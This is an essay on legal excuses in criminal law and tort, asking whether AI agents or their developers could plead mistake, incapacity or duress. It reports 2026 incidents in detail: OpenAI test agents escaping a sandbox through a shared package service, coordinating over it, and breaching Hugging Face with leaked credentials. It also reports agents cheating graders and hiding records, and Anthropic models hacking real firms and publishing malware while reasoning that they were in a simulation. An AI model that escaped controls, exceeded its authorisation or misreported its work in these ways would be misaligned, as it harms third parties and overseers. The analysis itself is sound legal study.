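# Mistake, Incapacity and Duress: Legal Excuses and Harms Caused by AI Agents

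## What an excuse is in criminal law and in tort

An excuse is a legal defence that admits the act was wrong but denies that the actor is to blame for it. A man who drives a getaway car because a robber is holding a gun to his head does something wrong by helping with the robbery, but hardly anybody would blame him. Over several centuries, and with human beings in mind, courts and legislatures have developed rules for cases like his and for people who act under a mistake or cannot understand or control what they are doing.

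AI agents raise the question of how far those rules apply. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person approving each step. It may harm other people by acting on false information or on instructions that an outsider has placed where it will find them. An agent has a developer, the company that builds the system; a deployer, which puts it to work; and a user, who gives it the task. One company can fill several of these roles.

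Whether someone has an excuse depends heavily on the kind of case, because criminal courts accept a fair range of excuses while tort courts accept very few. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and the court may punish the defendant. A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring somebody, for which the injured person sues, usually for money.

### Four ways of avoiding liability

A defendant who has caused harm may escape liability in four different ways, and lawyers themselves do not always keep them apart.

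The simplest is to deny an element, which means arguing that something the crime or tort requires is missing. A diner who takes a stranger's black umbrella from the stand, sure that it is her own, needs no defence to theft, because theft requires an intention to take someone else's property. A justification is a claim that the act was right, or at least permitted, in the circumstances. A passer-by who smashes a car window to get a baby out of the heat means to break the glass and knows the car is not his, but he is right to break it. The getaway driver knew what he was doing and the robbery was wrong, so his defence is an excuse. An exemption depends on the actor's status. A three-year-old who walks out of a shop with a chocolate bar does not need to plead a threat or a mistake, because criminal blame does not apply to three-year-olds, and no court would inquire into what she was thinking.

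These labels have practical consequences, which are easiest to see in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted this template for a criminal statute in 1962 and reissued it with explanatory notes in 1985. The Code is not itself law, but by the institute's count it had influenced thirty-four new state codes by then. Under the Code, a person may use force to protect himself against an attacker who is insane, under age or acting under duress, because the attack is unlawful even if the attacker has a defence. He has no such right against someone whose own force is justified. An excuse therefore protects only the excused person, and anyone who deliberately uses that person to commit a crime can be guilty of it himself.

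The categories sometimes overlap. Mistake is the most common excuse in ordinary life, but in criminal law it usually works as a denial of an element of the offence. Insanity resembles an excuse when it is brief, but is more like an exemption when it is lifelong.

### The criminal tests

Crimes require a state of mind, or mens rea, and the Code defines four grades. A person causes a result purposely when it is her conscious object, and knowingly when she is practically certain it will follow. She is reckless when she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent when she should be aware of such a risk and her failure to see it is a gross departure from reasonable care.

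Under section 2.04, a **mistake of fact** is a defence if it rules out whichever of these grades the crime requires, so the same mistake can defeat one charge but not another. Suppose a man points a gun at a friend as a joke, honestly but unreasonably certain that it is empty, and pulls the trigger, killing him. He cannot be convicted of a crime that requires him to have killed purposely or knowingly, but a jury could still convict him of a homicide offence for which negligence is enough. The New Jersey Supreme Court explained in *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton* that under the Model Penal Code a mistake need not be reasonable, unless the legislature has made negligence sufficient for the offence. (New Jersey's own statute refers to a defendant who "reasonably arrived" at his mistaken conclusion, which is hard to square with that principle.) H2O's *Mistakes of Law*, a chapter in an open-access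 casebook, points out that on this approach the word "mistake" adds nothing to the question of whether the defendant had the mens rea.

A defendant is still guilty, however, if his conduct would have been a different crime had the facts been as he supposed. A burglar who thinks he is breaking into a shop when he is breaking into a home can expect a conviction, but only at the grade that applies to a shop.

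**Mistake of law** is a much narrower excuse. Ignorance of the law is no excuse in the sense that knowing one's conduct is illegal is not normally an element of a crime. Section 2.04 makes two exceptions. The first applies when the defendant did not know of the statute and the authorities had not published it or otherwise made it reasonably available. The second applies when he reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong. That statement may be a statute, a court decision, an administrative permission or an interpretation by the official in charge of enforcing the law. Advice from the defendant's own lawyer is not on the list. *Understanding Criminal Law* (2018), a textbook, discusses the second exception as reasonable reliance. The defendant must prove that an exception applies.

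Some mistakes fall between the two kinds because the definition of the crime includes a legal question, such as whether the property belonged to someone else or whether the defendant had permission. A woman who takes back a bicycle because she misunderstands who legally owns it has made a mistake of law, but it may still defeat a charge of theft. England (2024) observed in *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law* that offences raise such issues more often as criminal law grows more complex, which brings the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse into apparent conflict with the requirement of a guilty mind.

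The traditional test of **insanity** comes from England. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed he was the victim of political persecution, shot the prime minister's secretary, and a jury acquitted him. Answering questions from the House of Lords, the judges then laid down that a defendant must show a defect of reason, from disease of the mind, such that he did not know the nature and quality of his act or did not know that it was wrong. That test concerns only knowledge. Section 4.01 of the Model Penal Code also covers failures of control, and it does not require total incapacity. It excuses a person who, because of mental disease or defect, lacks substantial capacity either to appreciate the criminality of his conduct or to conform his conduct to the law. A record of repeated crimes does not by itself amount to a mental disease. If the plea succeeds, the court must commit the defendant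 to custody for treatment until a court is satisfied that he can leave without danger to himself or others. The Code applies the same test of capacity to a person who was intoxicated through no doing of his own.

**Infancy** is an excuse based on age. At common law, a child under seven could not commit a crime, and for a child between seven and fourteen, the prosecution had to show that the child understood the act was wrong. Section 4.10 of the Code instead limits which courts can try a young defendant. A criminal court cannot try anyone who was under sixteen at the time of the alleged conduct, and it can try someone who was sixteen or seventeen only if the juvenile court lacks jurisdiction or waives it.

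**Duress**, in section 2.09, requires the use or threat of unlawful force, against the defendant or someone else, that "a person of reasonable firmness" in the same position could not have resisted. The test is therefore partly objective. Threats to the defendant's job or finances do not count. A defendant who recklessly put himself where threats were likely, for instance by joining a violent gang, loses the defence altogether. If he was merely negligent in doing so, he loses it only for crimes of negligence. The section does not cover danger from natural causes, so a defendant who broke the law to escape a flood would have to argue justification instead, by showing that he avoided a greater evil than he caused.

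### Why criminal law has excuses

Excuses make trials longer and give guilty people something to fake, so it is not obvious that a state should want them. Two explanations have dominated the English-speaking debate.

Jeremy Bentham gave his account of excuses in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), in a chapter on "cases unmeet for punishment". He considered punishment an evil that only its good effects could justify, chiefly the deterrence of crime. Where the threat of punishment cannot deter, he argued, punishing someone adds suffering without preventing any crime. The threat is too distant to influence very young children, the insane and people who are drunk. A person who acts by accident or mistake might well heed the threat, but does not know that it applies to what he is about to do. A person under threat from someone else faces a harm so great that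 the legal penalty cannot seem worse.

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this theory the "economy of threats" and objected that punishing a defendant whom no threat could have deterred may still deter others. Some people now risk committing crimes because they hope to pass them off as accidents or fits of madness, and a system without excuses might stop them. Hart offered no figures to show whether it would, but his point was that Bentham's defence of excuses depends on this question of fact. If excuses turned out to weaken deterrence, a follower of Bentham would have no reason left to keep them. Most people would find that conclusion wrong, because they regard excuses as a protection for the individual against the rest of society.

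Hart began with the law of contracts, wills and marriages. Mistake, coercion and insanity can make these transactions invalid because the law gives effect to them as expressions of what people choose, and a signature under threat does not express a choice. Hart proposed to see criminal law in the same way, as a "choosing system" in which people can find out roughly what penalties their actions will bring and then decide how to act. He asked his readers to imagine criminal law without excuses. People could no longer predict when they would end up in prison, since any accidental collision might put them there. Their choices would have less influence over what happened to them, and they would suffer punishment for things that had never given them any satisfaction. Hart's later version of the principle was that it is fair to punish only those who had the normal capacities to obey the law and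 a fair opportunity to use them.

He admitted that excuses probably weaken deterrence somewhat, and that they are worth little to someone so poor that hunger drives him to steal. But the theory explains better than Bentham's why a convicted person may complain of injustice, and not merely of waste, when a court ignores his excuse. The two accounts usually agree about sane adults, but they would differ on an actor that adjusts its behaviour to penalties but has no life of its own to plan.

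### Tort law and its refusal of excuses

Most tort claims about accidents are in negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove carelessness. The keeper of a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, even if he took every reasonable precaution. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, as when an employee injures someone in the course of the job and the employer is liable.

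The reasonable person standard leaves little room for personal shortcomings, as law students learn from *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack at the edge of his land, close to two of Vaughan's cottages. The hay was in such a state that people argued over whether it would catch fire, and they warned Menlove repeatedly over five weeks. He was insured, and said that he "would chance it". He did cut a sort of chimney through the stack, which may have made matters worse. The hay ignited spontaneously and the fire destroyed the cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that he should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking the highest order of intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this rule because it would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot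 of each individual", and held that the jury had rightly measured Menlove against a man of ordinary prudence. The warnings made this a convenient case for laying down a strict rule. One of the judges thought it plain that Menlove had been thinking of his insurance, so he might have lost even under the test his lawyers proposed.

Mental illness is a harder case than poor judgment, but it is generally no excuse in tort either. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Erma Veith, who drove into a truck after coming to believe that God had taken hold of her steering wheel. She had pressed the accelerator in order to fly like Batman. Chief Justice Hallows (1970) listed three reasons courts had given for holding insane people liable: where one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one who caused it; liability gives those with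 an interest in the insane person's property a motive to restrain that person; and an insanity defence would invite false claims.

Hallows nevertheless carved out an exception. He reasoned that a driver overcome by a mental disorder suddenly and without forewarning should be treated like one who has a heart attack at the wheel, because it is unjust to hold a person responsible for conduct she could not avoid when she had no way of knowing that she would be unable to avoid it. The exception did not help Veith's insurer. She had been having religious visions for some time before the accident, and the court held that the jury could infer from them that she had warning, although two jurors had seen no evidence of it and Hallows conceded that the evidence might not be strong. The criminal rule on duress has a similar condition, which also holds a person responsible for getting into trouble she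 could have foreseen.

The same court later showed that it meant the exception to be narrow. Justice Bradley (1996) wrote the opinion in a case about Roland Monicken, an Alzheimer's patient who had injured one of the staff looking after him in an institution. A lower court had used the case to drop the objective standard for people without mental capacity. The Supreme Court restored the standard and exempted only patients in institutions who injure their paid carers.

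American courts compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Many treat the youngest children as incapable of negligence, and the American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law applies that rule to children under five. Courts apply the adult standard when a child engages in a dangerous activity that is normally for adults, such as driving a car. Other road users cannot tell that the driver is fourteen, and they are entitled to the care they would expect from any other driver.

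An honest mistake is no defence to trespass, the tort of interfering with another person's land or goods. In *Basely v. Clarkson*, an English case of 1681, a man mowing his own meadow strayed over the boundary and cut some of his neighbour's grass. He had to pay because he had meant to cut that grass, even though he thought it was his own. Two centuries later an Illinois court reached the same result against hunters who had shot a man's dog in the good-faith belief that it was a wolf. Similarly, a prosecutor has no case against the diner who took the wrong umbrella, but the owner can sue her if it is damaged while she has it. Duress is no defence to trespass either. In *Gilbert v. Stone* (1647) the defendant pleaded that twelve armed men had threatened to kill him unless he entered the plaintiff's house and took his horse, and the court still held him liable.

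In a lecture reported in Harvard Law School's *Goldberg marks his appointment as Eli Goldston Professor of Law*, the Harvard law professor John Goldberg noted that criminal law recognises duress and provocation, and that even contract law arguably excuses some breaches for mistake or frustration of purpose. A person who commits a tort, by contrast, remains liable despite "a pretty good explanation". This difference is odd if tort law, like criminal law, is about wrongdoing. In the Harvard Law School interview *John Goldberg on inexcusable wrongs, torts and private law*, he said that a driver may be determined to be careful, and nearly always succeed, but still be liable for the one slip that injures somebody.

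In *Inexcusable Wrongs*, Goldberg (2015) argued that tort law can coherently reject excuses and still be about wrongs, rather than merely moving losses around, because it enables victims to hold wrongdoers answerable to them. A criminal court decides whether the state should condemn and punish the defendant, so it matters a great deal whether he deserves it. A tort claimant wants the person who wronged her to answer for her injury. That he was frightened, confused or not very bright may be a reason to think better of him, but she has still suffered a wrong at his hands. Goldberg added that holding people accountable in this way has nothing to do with vengeance.

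Not all tort scholars accept that tort refuses excuses so completely. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) proposed basing liability on the degree of risk the parties impose on each other and on whether the defendant had an excuse, which would give excuses a regular place in tort. The exception for sudden incapacity fits this theory well, and a criminal court could have given the same reason for it that Hallows did, that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not avoid. A defender of Goldberg's view could reply that a driver who loses her mind without warning has not been careless, which would make the exception a denial of an element of the tort. On either reading the exception is small, and apart from it and some breaches of statutory safety rules that courts will excuse, a defendant who fell below the standard of care is liable.

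### AI systems as defendants

An AI agent cannot currently be a defendant in a criminal or tort case, because AI systems are not legal persons. The crimes in the Model Penal Code are committed by a "person", which the Code defines to include any natural person and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. The law allows companies to own property, sue and be sued, but gives AI systems no such standing. Even if an injured person could win a judgment against an AI system, it would own nothing with which to pay.

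Excuses raise two separate questions. The first is whether an AI agent could have an excuse for what it did, if legislators or judges ever decided to assess its conduct directly. The second is whether the people and companies behind the agent could have an excuse of their own, perhaps because they misjudged what the system would do. The second question can come up in court without any change in the law.

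## Two cases from 2026: AI agents that broke into outside companies

In July 2026 two AI developers disclosed, nine days apart, that their agents had broken into outside companies' computer systems. Both were testing how well their models could hack, and neither had asked its agents to attack those companies. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic had told its agents that they had no internet connection, but they did have one and used it. Most of what the public knows about events inside the two developers comes from the developers, and both have a stake in how courts and regulators see those events.

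### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no permitted route to the internet. But they could get software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes how they used it for other purposes.

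Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It switched off the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its products, and ran the agents without the standing instructions its products give a model or the system that automatically reviews a model's actions. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It found that its products' instructions and surrounding software can make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It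 also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced both figures after the event, and the monitoring may have improved in the meantime. Still, the company already used precautions of this kind elsewhere, which matters for any claim that it was careless.

The trouble began on 12 May, during training, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. The team did not shut anything down, according to a timeline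 that Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, compiled from OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI's investigators later discovered that agents in training had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI later established that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before the alert.

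The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over that day and the next, closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

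OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. But one team had seen the board in May, and the staff who handled the June alert had also identified it. A court may have to decide whether these employees' knowledge counts as the company's, even if it never reached those leaders.

By 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw. Some that were stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of its servers by using credentials they had found exposed online and exploiting flaws in its systems. They copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Nguyen and colleagues counted 700 agents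 that took part in the intrusion.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had reached it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them saw a problem. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but weighed that against its goal of finding the solution. Another paused because its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent carried on, treating the message as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI also found that cheating had become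 more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. On 20 July they connected the agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found one last related version still running and shut it down.

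The law may not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and found only one category that might fit. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke them, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When they wrote, in July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI has since reported that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records to conceal cheating. This is further evidence of deception, but not of a greater risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest requirement to meet.

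OpenAI arranged an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their 91-page analysis also appeared on 26 August. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, after all the earlier warnings, so the evidence of what staff knew in May and June is OpenAI's own account.

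That account includes a concession that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, in the technical report's wording. The summary uses "should have", which is closer to an admission of carelessness, though negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have recognised at the time, not on hindsight.

### Anthropic's test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and identified three incidents the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in all. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither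 had noticed a break-in.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, and Anthropic says that neither firm knew. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the released products' safeguards against hacking. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

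The three incidents involved three different models. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It broke in, took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

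Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if it were on the real internet. It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that the environment was staged.

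The third, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and had no connection with the exercise, and it stopped without prompting.

In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now found that the models' reasoning was biased, in that they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and that they were reckless. By recklessness Anthropic means a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. This is broader than the Model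 Penal Code's definition, which requires awareness of the risk.

The new assessment relied partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from some point in the original run, often after changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was not a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the run without the preceding context were much more likely to judge that the system was real. A plea of mistake on Mythos 5's behalf would have to assume that it was simply mistaken, and these findings make that doubtful.

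Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model continued the attack in most of the restarted runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In July Anthropic had cautiously noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, which would fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better. The restarted runs weaken that reading. However, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. They took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

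Anthropic's first search also missed a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by Anthropic, points out that the model had internet access by design in that test, so a connection left open by accident does not explain this incident.

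METR has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents independently. The agreement gives it wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. No report on the incidents appears to have come out by early December 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the speed of the company's research, not the incidents. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from that assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For now, Anthropic is the only source for the comparison between the three models.

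### The lawsuit and the official inquiries

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion. It filed the case with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported. LASST is suing on its own behalf, not Hugging Face's, under California's Unfair Competition Law. It argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources.

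That law covers business practices that are either unlawful or unfair, and LASST alleges both. It argues that the practices were unlawful because OpenAI violated California's computer-crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to do so, and by taking or using data from them. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint alleges that the agents knowingly entered without permission, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding finding out. LASST also relies on a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It argues that the practices were unfair because OpenAI leaves other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

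The allegation about employees and officers will probably be the hardest to prove. OpenAI's own chronology shows that staff knew weeks in advance that agents were getting around controls inside the company, and that one team had seen them reach the internet. But it does not show that anyone there knew before 20 July that the company's agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

LASST is asking for an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers, or causing them to be accessed, without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Much of this is already illegal, but a company that disobeys an injunction can also be held in contempt of court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hoped an order would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop their systems. OpenAI calls the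 suit "completely without merit". The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

Public authorities have also opened inquiries. On 3 November, Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (the federal consumer protection and competition agency), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already asked a court on 28 September to temporarily halt OpenAI's development of its technology.

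Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue". They want investigators to start with the decisions of OpenAI's managers rather than the behaviour of its models. They also note that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

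## The view that an AI agent could plead mistake, incapacity or duress

No court can currently try an AI agent, but some criminal lawyers have argued since 2010 that existing criminal law could handle such a trial. They reason that if a machine can satisfy the definition of a crime, it must also be able to raise the defences to that crime, because a court must consider both to decide whether the accused was at fault.

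### From liability to defences

The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy opened this debate with *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), which proposed three models of liability. Under "perpetration via another", a person uses the AI system as a tool for a crime. The system is then an innocent agent, the legal term for a guiltless party whom someone else uses to commit an offence. Under "natural probable consequence", a programmer or user sets out to commit one crime and the system commits a different one that was a likely result. Under "direct liability", the system itself is the offender, and this is the only model in which it needs an excuse.

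In the doctoral thesis *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini reconstructs Hallevy's case for direct liability. Hallevy starts from the claim that criminal law requires an offender to have certain abilities, and that a machine with those abilities need not resemble a human being in any other way. The offender must perform an act, but Hallevy drops the traditional requirement that an act be a willed bodily movement, so even a simple machine can perform one.

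For many crimes the offender must also be aware of what it is doing. Hallevy divides awareness into taking in information through the senses and combining it into a general picture. His example is a robot guard that detects a movement, asks who is there and checks the answer against its records, much as a human guard would.

Hallevy applies to AI systems a presumption about intention that courts apply to people. Someone who knowingly acts while foreseeing a result as highly probable is presumed to intend that result. A system satisfies the presumption if it calculates that its action will very probably kill somebody and acts on that calculation. His test for negligence requires that the system was unaware of a fact, that it was generally capable of such awareness, and that a reasonable person could have been aware of that fact.

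Hallevy's (2015) *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* extended the theory to the general defences. Its fifth chapter, *Negative Fault Elements and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats fault as having a positive side, the mental element that should be in the offender's mind, and a negative side, the defences, which concern what should not be there. A court would have to consider both sides to apply the full test.

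The chapter divides the defences into those *in personam*, which concern the offender (infancy, insanity, intoxication and mistake), and those *in rem*, which concern the act and its circumstances (self-defence, necessity and duress). Most English-speaking lawyers would put duress with insanity, as an excuse, because what the threatened person does is still wrong. But Hallevy's grouping has an advantage when applied to a machine, because a court could examine the threat without first settling whether the machine was afraid.

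A prosecutor who argues that a system "knew" it had no permission because it had processed the relevant information will find it hard to deny that a system that had processed false information was "mistaken" in the same sense. Gervais and Nay (2026) defend this way of using mental terms in *The Phantom Agent*. They accept that AI systems lack minds in any conventional sense, but argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of what happens in someone's mind. Courts infer it from behaviour, attribute it to companies, and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction.

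Companies are also Hallevy's main precedent. In 2010 he saw no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI system. In the preface to the 2015 book, he concedes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, at least for now, but argues that "this odd consequence is inevitable" unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

*Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, Charney's review of Hallevy's earlier book on robots, objected that the machines of the time had nothing like the awareness and will Hallevy described. She also criticized him for limiting liability to "strong AI" without clearly defining it. The first objection is weaker now that agents can plan and carry out a break-in, but the missing definition is still a problem because a court would have to know which systems could stand trial.

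### Hu's three conditions

In *Robot Criminals*, Ying Hu (2019) would hold a robot criminally liable only if it can make moral decisions, communicate the reasons for them, and act on them. As Giannini explains these conditions, the decisions must be nontrivial, meaning choices between actions that ordinary members of society might consider right or wrong. The robot must be able to tell people what it decided, what the alternatives were and how much weight it gave to each. It must also have permission to act on its surroundings without immediate human supervision.

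Hu defends holding robots criminally liable on both moral and practical grounds. Labelling a robot a criminal expresses society's disapproval and may relieve some of the victim's distress, which matters most when no human is sufficiently at fault. It may also help investigators, because people who did nothing wrong would have a reason to cooperate. Hu would write a separate criminal code for robots and might hold them to higher standards than people, for example by punishing a robot for failing to help someone whom a human bystander would have no duty to help. A legislature that set higher standards for robots could also give them narrower excuses.

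The agents of 2026 come close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI's agents worked without anyone approving each step. Some wrote down reasons for and against attacking Hugging Face, and a few refused. The most doubtful condition is that agents can communicate their reasons, and excuses depend on it because a plea of mistake or duress needs evidence of what the agent took to be true. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) treat a model's written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the behaviour. They compare it with the options the model had and with what the model does when they change the situation slightly. A court would probably have to make the same comparisons.

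### Mistake

Mistake is the easiest excuse to apply to a machine, because it requires only that the system represent the situation incorrectly. Jacob Turner, whose work Giannini discusses, gives the example of a factory robot that takes a worker's head for a component and crushes it, which he compares to a mistake of fact. He distinguishes this from a machine that has the facts right but applies the wrong rule to them, such as a toaster that burns down the house to toast all the bread.

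An honest mistake, such as a man's certainty that a gun was empty, can defeat a charge that requires purpose or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. If the charge requires only negligence, it matters whether the mistake was reasonable.

Anthropic's test runs are a good case for applying the two tests because the company had incorrectly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Suppose the charge was knowingly breaking into a computer without permission. A model that believed it was attacking a fictional target would lack the required knowledge. The rule under which a burglar who thinks he is in a shop is still guilty would not apply either, because attacking a fictional company in an authorised exercise is not a crime.

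Claude Opus 4.7 has the weakest plea, because in every run it eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real. In two of the runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is a belief about permission. If honest, that belief could still defeat the charge, but it was hardly reasonable. Companies do hire outsiders to attack their systems, but Anthropic's instructions described a simulation, and nothing in the published account suggests that the model had any evidence of the company's consent.

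Claude Mythos 5 had more evidence at the beginning for its belief that the target was part of an exercise. Anthropic points out that hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a target can look real without being real. The model relied on the 2026 date on the computers and on its failure to recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates for its connections. A person would have known the year, but the error is easier to understand in a model trained on older text.

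The model's next actions make its belief look unreasonable. To publish its malicious package, it needed an account on a public software registry, which required an email address. The first email services it tried required a phone number, so it looked for a free one, tried several ways of getting money to buy one, and finally found an email provider that did not require one. Anthropic concluded that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

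It is uncertain whether the belief was even honest. The Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the defendant actually believes that the fact is not so. Mythos 5 had recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet before it reasoned its way to an answer that let it continue. In Anthropic's later experiments, clearer signs that the setting was real did little to change its behaviour. On similar evidence, a jury might conclude that a human defendant had not wanted to know the truth.

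The internal research model has the best claim to an honest mistake. It stopped once it noticed that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the task. A defence lawyer would argue that stopping shows its earlier belief was sincere, although the restarted runs weaken that argument. It is harder to show that the belief was reasonable, because the model had by then scanned thousands of targets, far more than one would expect in a closed exercise.

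All three models could therefore argue that they were honestly mistaken in at least part of what they did, but they would struggle to show that their mistakes were reasonable. The distinction would matter less in tort, since even a reasonable mistake is no defence to trespass.

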